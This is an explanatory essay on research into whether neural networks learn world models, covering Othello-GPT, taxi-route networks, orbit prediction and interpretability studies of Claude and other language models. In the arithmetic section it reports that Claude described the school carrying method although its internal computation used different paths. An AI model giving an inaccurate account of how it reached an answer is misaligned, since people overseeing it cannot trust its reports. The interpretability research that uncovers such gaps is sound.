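The probe might also be reading the board from activity that doesn't affect the network's predictions. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activity until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then let the network finish its calculation. The next layer sometimes changed the disc back, so they repeated the adjustment at each later layer. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's top eight predictions, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the network's predictions without the adjustment. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts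 as two errors, which means the network chose about one illegal move per 17 positions.

In another thousand cases, they changed the board to one that legal play could never produce. The average error was even lower, at 0.06. The network can't have memorized what to do on these boards, because no game in its training data led to one. This is strong evidence that it uses its representation of the board to find legal moves.

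### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probe that failed had classified discs by colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" needs only one set. A linear probe for "black" doesn't work on this code because the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

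The result makes it less likely that the probe, rather than the network, was computing the state of the board. It also let Nanda and colleagues intervene more simply. They changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed pattern of activity for "mine" or "yours", and removed a disc by adding one for "empty". The network's predictions then matched the altered board about as well as in the earlier experiment, and better when a disc was removed.

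The represented board doesn't explain everything the network does, however. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, it should complete the board in an earlier layer. In the second half of the game, it often completed the moves first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and more of those are legal moves. But changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions, so the network apparently uses both the board and the simpler rules.

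Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 tentatively concluded that it works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it, although they couldn't rule out a compact general method alongside them. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) cites this among findings suggesting that networks' world models are collections of learned heuristics rather than clean, humanlike mental models.

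A network can have both local rules and a board representation, because it can use the rules to compute the board. A person would replay the game move by move, but an eight-layer network has only eight steps of calculation for up to 60 moves, so it needs a shortcut. The local rules would matter more if they failed on unusual boards, but in this network they seldom did.

Other networks have given similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. Li and colleagues describe a network that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on lists of chess moves in 2021, which mostly predicted legal moves and seemed to track the board. Gupta and Pruthi cite later work that found an internal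 representation of the board in a language model trained on chess.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report a stronger result about chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that the network in the chess program Leela represents the best future moves and relies on them in some positions. But Leela is given the board position and was trained to choose strong moves, so the finding doesn't show what a network learns by predicting records.

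### Taxi routes without a map

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without knowing anything about the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh is wrong only when a column is full. If we count every combination of column heights as one position, the share with no full column is

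$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

Every move the program might make is legal in all of those positions. To expose the program, an examiner has to look many moves ahead, to where two different positions allow different moves.

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random routes. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn. The first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of start and end points it had never seen.

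Their coherence test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so a driver has the same options after either one. In the table, "consistent" is the share of these pairs for which the network accepted the same continuations after both routes. The last two columns give the share of journeys that were valid when the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

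| Training routes | Location decoded | Consistent | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 92% | 5% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, at least 96 per cent of each network's journeys were valid. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys should include one, because the average shortest route in the training data has about 40 tokens. Nearly a third of the first network's journeys failed, so a single detour was usually enough to ruin the route, even though the researchers always left a way to reach the destination.

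Vafa and colleagues also used each network's routes to reconstruct a map of the city. Their program kept the real intersections and added a made-up street only when a route was impossible on real streets. Even the map from the network trained on random routes was full of streets that pointed the wrong way or would have needed flyovers. When the researchers put errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map stayed close to the real one, so random errors don't explain the made-up streets.

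The drawing shows what Manhattan would have to look like for the routes to make sense, not a map stored in the network, which may have no single map. The consistency test is also strict, since it samples 30 continuations and one disagreement fails the whole comparison. If each continuation had 25 turns, a network that was inconsistent on one turn in a thousand would fail more than half the time. That may be why the third network scored only 50 per cent on this test but handled detours so well. The other two networks failed both tests, so the strictness of this one doesn't fully explain their poor results.

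In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause in the training objective. If two histories call for different next tokens, next-token prediction does little to make a network represent them alike, even when they lead to the same place soon afterwards. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead brings such histories closer together, but it can also teach the network steps that don't exist. In a toy world with only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, a network that had to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues added a penalty that ties each prediction to the network's later internal states. They report more legal routes and better handling of disruptions, both on artificial graphs and on the taxi data.

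### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they showed it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

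They next trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The distance doesn't appear in the first formula at all. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

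That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A light planet follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, so a network can predict its positions without representing the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing two force values from every test system, so that the network only had to account for distance. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the network did no better.

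In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and making each interval a token. At the start of training, the network treats neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

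They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and varied how many past positions each could see. If the time step Δ*t* is short, Newton's laws give the next position from only the last two:

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

Here *a* is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, and a linear probe could read the force from it almost perfectly. A network given 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse instead, and represented the force less accurately. But it made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to small errors.

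A network may therefore have learned something about orbits even if researchers don't find Newton's law in it. Kepler's ellipses also describe the planets' orbits, and they worked better for this task. But they can't predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine, whereas a law of forces still applies once the engine's push is added. Liu and colleagues expect only force-based networks to cope with radically new situations, but they didn't test this by giving the network a new task. They showed only that the force can be read from the network, and didn't intervene on it.

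### Passing two tests and failing two

A network can represent the state of its world, use that representation, and still be incoherent. Suppose a network trained on taxi routes has one internal code for an intersection when the taxi arrives from the south and another when it arrives from the east. A probe can learn to recognize both codes and so decode the location. If a researcher swaps in the code for a different intersection, the network predicts turns that suit the new location, so it uses the code. But it has learned separately which turns can follow each code, and may allow a left turn after one but not the other. If someone then uses only taxis from the south to teach it that this intersection has a traffic light, it won't apply the lesson to taxis from the east.

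The copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games comes closest to a real example. A probe could read most of the board from its activations, and Li and colleagues found that altering the represented squares affected its predictions. Vafa and colleagues later ran their coherence and detour tests on this copy and on one trained on random games. When two openings led to the same board, the championship copy almost never allowed the same continuations after both, while the random-game copy did so 98 per cent of the time. When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of each copy's choices, the championship copy completed 5 per cent of games legally, compared with 97 per cent for the random-game copy.

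| Network | Decoding | Use | Coherence | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Passed | Passed | Passed | Untested |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | Mostly passed | Some evidence | Failed | Failed with detours |
| Taxi network, shortest routes | Passed | Untested | Failed | Failed with detours |
| Orbit network | Positions only roughly | Untested | Untested | Failed |

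Detours are a mild test of transfer, and they aren't new to a network that learned from random moves. Vafa and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a new Othello network. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 labelled games. If it had organized its knowledge by board, it should have given the same label to any two games that reached the same board. It often gave them different labels, and overall it did no better than a network with no previous training on Othello.

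Yet when they trained it to judge something more natural, such as which colour has more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network trained from scratch. So predicting moves had taught it something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues suspect that such networks recover only enough of the board to find the next legal moves. A network they trained to draw the whole board often got discs wrong, but the board it drew still allowed the same moves as the real one. Discs that don't matter now may matter later, but the network processes the whole move list again at every turn and can work them out then.

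For both Othello and taxis, random data gave the most coherent networks. Experts avoid bad moves and taxi drivers avoid pointless turns, so their records rarely show what can happen in unusual positions. But the random datasets were also larger, with well over a hundred times as many games as the championship data and about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route data. The experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

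Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a flawless world model would fall short of human understanding. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer made of falling dominoes tests whether 641 is prime. A model that tracks every domino can capture that a certain domino stays up because its neighbours do, but it misses the better explanation, which is that 641 is prime. This is a good reason not to equate tracking a world with understanding it, but it doesn't make tracking a mere trick. A world model could also include abstract facts such as primality, although Gupta and Pruthi think this would make the idea of a world model harder to test.

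### From small worlds to the web

Othello-GPT disproves the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn nothing beyond which tokens tend to occur together. It developed a usable representation of the board, although its training data never described one. Language models train in the same way, so they could also develop representations of the things their text describes. Researchers can learn whether they have done so for kitchens, contracts or people's motives only by examining the models themselves. The taxi networks are a reason for caution about language models too, because a model's output can be fluent and mostly correct even when its knowledge fails after one unexpected change.

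The failures are harder to generalize. Othello has fixed rules, and a complete list of moves determines the board exactly. Web text is incomplete and often contradictory, which should make a coherent model harder to learn. But it also contains explanations of the world it describes. Language models are trained on physics textbooks, while the orbit network was trained only on coordinates and the taxi networks were given no maps or sentences about Manhattan. People usually write with a purpose, as players do in championship games, but their writing is far more varied than any collection of taxi routes.

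Both groups also ran small tests on language models. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further statements consistently only 21 per cent of the time. The taxi networks showed the same pattern, though GPT-4 had certainly read about people and seats. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is a poor guide to current models.

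In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Someone who recognized them could have used one value to find the constant in Newton's law, then calculated the others from the distances. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems. It also didn't check whether the models would have done better if told what the numbers were, so it can't show whether they failed to recognize the force or failed to calculate it.

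## What do researchers find inside large language models?

Researchers usually study one ability at a time in models trained on ordinary text, because there is no equivalent of Othello-GPT's board to check the model's activity against. They look for the internal activity behind a particular answer and test their explanation with causal interventions.

### Continuing a pattern that nobody wrote

Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. Parts of the network called attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones.

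Suppose a text contains the made-up words "zorp blick" and, a page later, "zorp" again. One attention head has already added to the vector for "blick" the information that "zorp" came before it. When "zorp" reappears, a head in a later layer finds this information and raises the probability the model gives to "blick" as the next word. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, called this later head an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They identified such heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the models couldn't have memorized.

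In 34 models, induction heads appeared early in training, during the same short period when the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models took away much of that improvement. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, although some of their heads also matched looser patterns, such as a phrase and its translation.

Induction heads let a model produce word combinations that don't appear in its training text. But they work equally well on physics and on nonsense, so they aren't evidence that the model knows any subject.

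### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places, historical figures and creative works. They trained linear probes to read each place's coordinates, or each person's or work's date, from the models' internal activity. In the largest model, the probe accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in position among places around the world that it hadn't seen. Accuracy was much lower for locations within New York City. More flexible probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so the models' code for place must be fairly simple.

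Critics can point out that word statistics already contain a rough map. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from how their names were distributed in text. This works because writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. A language model could have built its map from the same clues, but it would still be a map.

Whether a model uses a piece of information matters more than whether a probe can find it. A probe that reads a city's latitude doesn't show that the model uses that latitude when someone asks which of two cities is further north. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that respond to place or date, which suggests that the model does use such information.

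### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced arithmetic more closely in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. Each neuron in such a model tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement network that imitates the model's neurons with 30 million "features", which are active less often and easier to interpret. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how features influenced one another as the network produced its answer. Because the graph describes only the replacement network, they tested its predictions by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

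When Claude adds 36 and 59, two paths run in parallel. The first estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The second finds the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table gives a result ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to produce 95.

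To see why this is enough, suppose that "near 92" means between 88 and 97.

| What the model has worked out | Sums still possible |
|---|---|
| Both numbers are between 0 and 99 | 199 |
| The sum ends in 5 | 20 |
| The sum is between 88 and 97 | 10 |
| The sum ends in 5 and is between 88 and 97 | 1 |

If the model's estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, only one of them ends in 5, so the model never has to carry a 1. But the estimate must be fairly good. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is too rough, because it gives 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105.

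The method also needs little storage. The table for last digits has 100 entries, whereas a table of every sum of two numbers up to 99 would need 10,000. Claude uses the same table in very different settings. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. That volume came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

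When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Their graph showed the same two paths as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add separately. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer, though people often misreport their mental processes too.

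### Does a bag of heuristics make an algorithm?

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a less impressive method in several openly available models, including Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). A small share of the neurons did most of the arithmetic, and each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to the size of one of the numbers or to its remainder after division.

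The researchers sorted the neurons by the kind of rule they followed. When they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a problem, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off others. They concluded that the models add up the outputs of a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorizing answers or using a robust algorithm.

The findings of Nikankin's group mostly agree with Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 gives a rough size, and a neuron for remainders can give the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues also call Claude's two paths heuristics. But their graph has steps that depend on earlier ones, while Nikankin's group explains most of the accuracy by an unordered combination of rules. The two groups studied different models with different tools, so both descriptions could be right.

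The heuristics amount to an algorithm over any range of numbers where combining them always gives the right answer. For numbers below 100, this happens if the size estimate is always close enough and the last digit is always correct, even though no single rule could add two numbers on its own. If only the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten, so the model's mistakes could help show which path had failed.

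The combination has a more serious weakness with longer numbers, because a larger range needs new rules. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with adding seven-digit numbers, whereas the school method repeats one step for each column. The adding circuits that Choi classified as computing without knowing have a similar limit. A model that writes out its working could follow the school method by reusing its small addition table for each column.

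This kind of fixed-range addition doesn't really fit the description "cheap trick", because the rules track real properties of numbers and the model computes each answer anew. But while we can reasonably assume that a person who adds two-digit numbers correctly knows the general method, we shouldn't assume the same of a model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorized a similar sentence or identified the state first. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Their graph of the model's computation also included a direct path from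 Dallas to Austin, so the model used two-step recall and a direct association at the same time.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests the common assumption that a model can't plan if it predicts one word at a time. The researchers gave Claude a line of poetry ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped it choose the word "like" earlier in that line, which led into a comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time.

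Training a model to predict one token at a time can still teach it to plan ahead, because the next word of a poem often depends on how the line will end. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their replacement network may have missed some of the features.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they say are a biased sample and capture only a small part of what the model does. Their experiments therefore show that Claude sometimes recalls facts in two steps and plans rhymes, but not how often. The model may handle the other three quarters in much the same way, without the tools being able to show it yet, or the tools may work mainly where the model's computation happens to be orderly.

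### A shared workspace

Some of the same researchers at Anthropic later tested more prompts with a cheaper method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that makes a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

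$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the vector for token *t* at layer ℓ, and *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> is the last layer's vector for the same or a later token. The fraction is a matrix (a Jacobian) that describes how a small change in the first vector would alter the second. The 𝔼 means the researchers averaged this matrix over token positions in a thousand texts.

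The averaging matters because activity for "spider" might make a model write "eight" in one text and "web" in another. Across many texts, its most consistent effect is to make the word "spider" more likely. The network's last step turns final vectors into scores for words, so applying that step to the averaged matrix gives a pattern of activity for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers use this method, which they call the Jacobian lens, to list the words that a model is disposed to write, even if it never writes them.

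For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not contain the word "spider", but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar replacements on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step. The new answer became the model's top choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus.

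The group compares these patterns to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of information when their brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. The researchers ask whether different processes in Claude can use the same information, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

One experiment changed "France" to "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and the model gave China's answer to each. Across 192 similar trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. This may be because the lens depends on vocabulary, or because the model handles small numbers elsewhere.

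A test with Spanish passages showed that the model doesn't need the workspace to continue a text fluently. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, the model named French as the language of the passage, and gave Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each token across a range of layers. In the strongest version of this test, two-step recall fell from near perfect to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

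These results partly support both sides. A model can continue text fluently without using the representations it needs for flexible reasoning, so fluency alone is weak evidence of such reasoning. But the model does have those representations and needs them to answer other questions.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) accepts that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory. He and his colleagues reproduced the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure about the finer details and doesn't judge the comparison with a global workspace.

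Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for some of the two-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris without first identifying France. Replacing "France" would then affect the answer only by changing the Frenchness, and replacing "Paris" at the same layers should work about as well. In the Anthropic tests, replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier than replacing the answer, which counts against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two replacements worked about equally well.

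The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the brain theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they consider the finding a landmark but still see large differences between the model and the brain. Loops between brain regions keep a thought active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. Later analyses suggested that those words express only about six ideas, since many of them overlap. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the workspace already exists in the base model, and that post-training adds the assistant's point of view. If that is right, learning to predict text was enough to produce the workspace.

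The lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name, and its lists don't show how the concepts relate to each other. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't show who bit whom. The lens also can't yet show whether a model has worked out who feared violence in Winograd's sentence about the parade permit.

### The same picture from a disordered network

A network can produce good output without being well organized inside. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using small networks that each draw one picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. Some of the pictures, including one of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting.

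The researchers trained another network by the usual method of gradual adjustment until it drew nearly the same skull. They then changed the connections in both networks one at a time. In the bred network, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained one, similar changes distorted the skull haphazardly. The researchers call the trained network's organization a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network works out the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs unrelated parts.

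Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem and that it limits their creativity and ability to generalize. Their main experiments don't show this. A network can draw one fixed skull without representing that mouths can open, whereas a language model is trained on text about mouths opening and closing in many situations. Claude reuses one addition feature for sums, astronomy and journal dates, which is evidence against complete fracture. Its separate routes from Dallas to Austin look more like the disorder that Kumar and colleagues describe, though a second route could also make a system more reliable.

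The skulls do show that we can't judge how well organized a network is from correct output alone. The orderly examples from Claude can't establish that the whole model is orderly, because researchers looked for recognizable features and published the cases where they found them.

### Grades of understanding

Philosophers have proposed ways to decide what these findings say about a model's mind. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, begins with a more basic question than understanding, which is whether models use representations at all or rely only on memorization and look-up. On his account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

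- **Information:** knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the thing.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables behaviour related to the thing that stays reliable when conditions change slightly.
- **Role:** the state helps cause that behaviour.

The conditions are jointly sufficient, though Yetman doesn't say that each is necessary. He explains them with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available where it was printed. A traveller uses the map to find streets and does nothing with the information about ink, so the map represents only the streets. If the traveller could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it wouldn't represent even the streets.

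The code for place in Llama 2 clearly meets the information condition, but probes alone can't establish the other three. The evidence for Claude's intermediate "Texas" is better, because replacing it with "California" changes the answer in a way that fits what the two internal states represent. The behaviour condition requires more than one successful replacement, so the experiments on many prompts help. Yetman argues that models use representations in at least some cases, but remains neutral on whether this gives them concepts, beliefs or understanding.

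In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three grades of understanding by the kind of connection involved. The table adds examples from the experiments.

| Grade | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Connect different descriptions of one thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
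| State of the world | Connect things through particular facts, and keep track of changes | Dallas linked to Texas; Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Replace separate memorized facts with a compact rule that connects them | Small networks that learn a general rule for arithmetic |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When researchers at Anthropic set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take the feature's responses as evidence that it is about this bridge in particular, and the effect of raising its activation as evidence that the model uses it.

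Their best evidence for the highest grade is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, which suggests that it has replaced its memorized answers with a shorter rule. The clearest cases are small networks trained on narrow problems such as arithmetic, so they show what training can produce but don't establish what a language model has learned about law or medicine.

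Claude's method of addition partly qualifies for the highest grade. Claude has memorized 100 facts about last digits and connects them through a compact procedure that covers thousands of sums, but it has no rule that works for numbers of any length.

Beckmann and Queloz also emphasize that the more advanced mechanisms don't replace the simpler ones. A model may use a general rule, a memorized phrase and a rough association to answer the same question, so it has no single level of understanding. In the Dallas example, both the two-step route and the shortcut lead to "Austin". To find out which one the model relies on without looking inside it, researchers would have to ask a question on which the two routes give different answers.

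## How far do language models succeed beyond what their training text contains?

Questions that nobody has answered in writing are hard to find, because no one can search all the text a large model was trained on, and a newly worded question can be essentially the same as one already answered.

Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training text. They usually try to keep test questions out of the training data, but developers of language models copy trillions of tokens from the web, where people post and discuss popular tests. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which reworded test questions got past filters that look for matching strings of words, and still affected scores.

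Test scores sometimes show signs of contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. People had done better on the 2025 exam, so it was probably no harder, but the models did worse. One explanation is that the models had trained on the 2024 questions. Training a model only on text from before a chosen date would remove this doubt, but developers don't build their leading models that way.

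### Between the examples or beyond them

A question that isn't in the training text may still lie between questions that are. Some critics say that language models only interpolate in this sense. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun tested the idea in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), using a standard geometric definition in which a new point counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of the known points, and as extrapolation otherwise.

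With one measurement, interpolation is common. A new person's height nearly always falls between the shortest and the tallest in a large sample. But if we describe her by a hundred measurements, some combination of them, such as long arms with a short back and wide feet, will almost certainly lie outside the range of everyone measured so far. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a theorem gives the approximate number of examples needed before new points usually fall between them:

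$$N \approx \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

At 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion examples, and at 200 it is about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The vectors inside a large language model have thousands of dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same thing with real pictures. When they looked at only ten of the 512 dimensions in an image-recognition network's internal vectors, at least 90 per cent of the test images lay between the training images. With 30 dimensions, the share was 14 per cent for one dataset and no more than 1 per cent for the other two. Networks still recognize such images well, so whether a new point lies inside or outside the known range is a poor guide to whether a network will handle it correctly.

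The experiments used images and artificial data, but the same geometry applies to text, so by this definition language models also extrapolate. That is a modest achievement, since a network that recognizes handwritten digits extrapolates too. Critics could also define interpolation differently. If the data lie along a curve that winds through many dimensions, a network might fill in the gaps along the curve, which looks like interpolation in the everyday sense even though the new points aren't averages of the old ones. But nobody knows how to draw such a curve through all the text on the web. Researchers can learn more by examining what an answer depends on, or by changing one feature of a familiar task and checking whether the model can still do it.

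### Tracing answers to documents

Ruis and colleagues asked which training documents had most affected a model's answers. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the whole model again and compare the answers, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They estimated the effect instead with an influence function:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here ∇*L*(*x*) describes how training on document *x* changes each of the model's parameters, and ∇*f* describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with those parameters. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters change. A document gets a high score if training on it makes the answer more likely while raising the loss on the other documents only a little.

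The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they ranked five million passages from the training data by influence, then searched the top 500 for the answer.

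| Questions | Answer in the top 500, smaller model | Answer in the top 500, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the solution among the five million passages, but the passages containing those steps had little influence. The influential passages tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. For every slope question, the 100 most influential passages for the larger model included one that gave the method in code or mathematical notation. A passage that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different passages.

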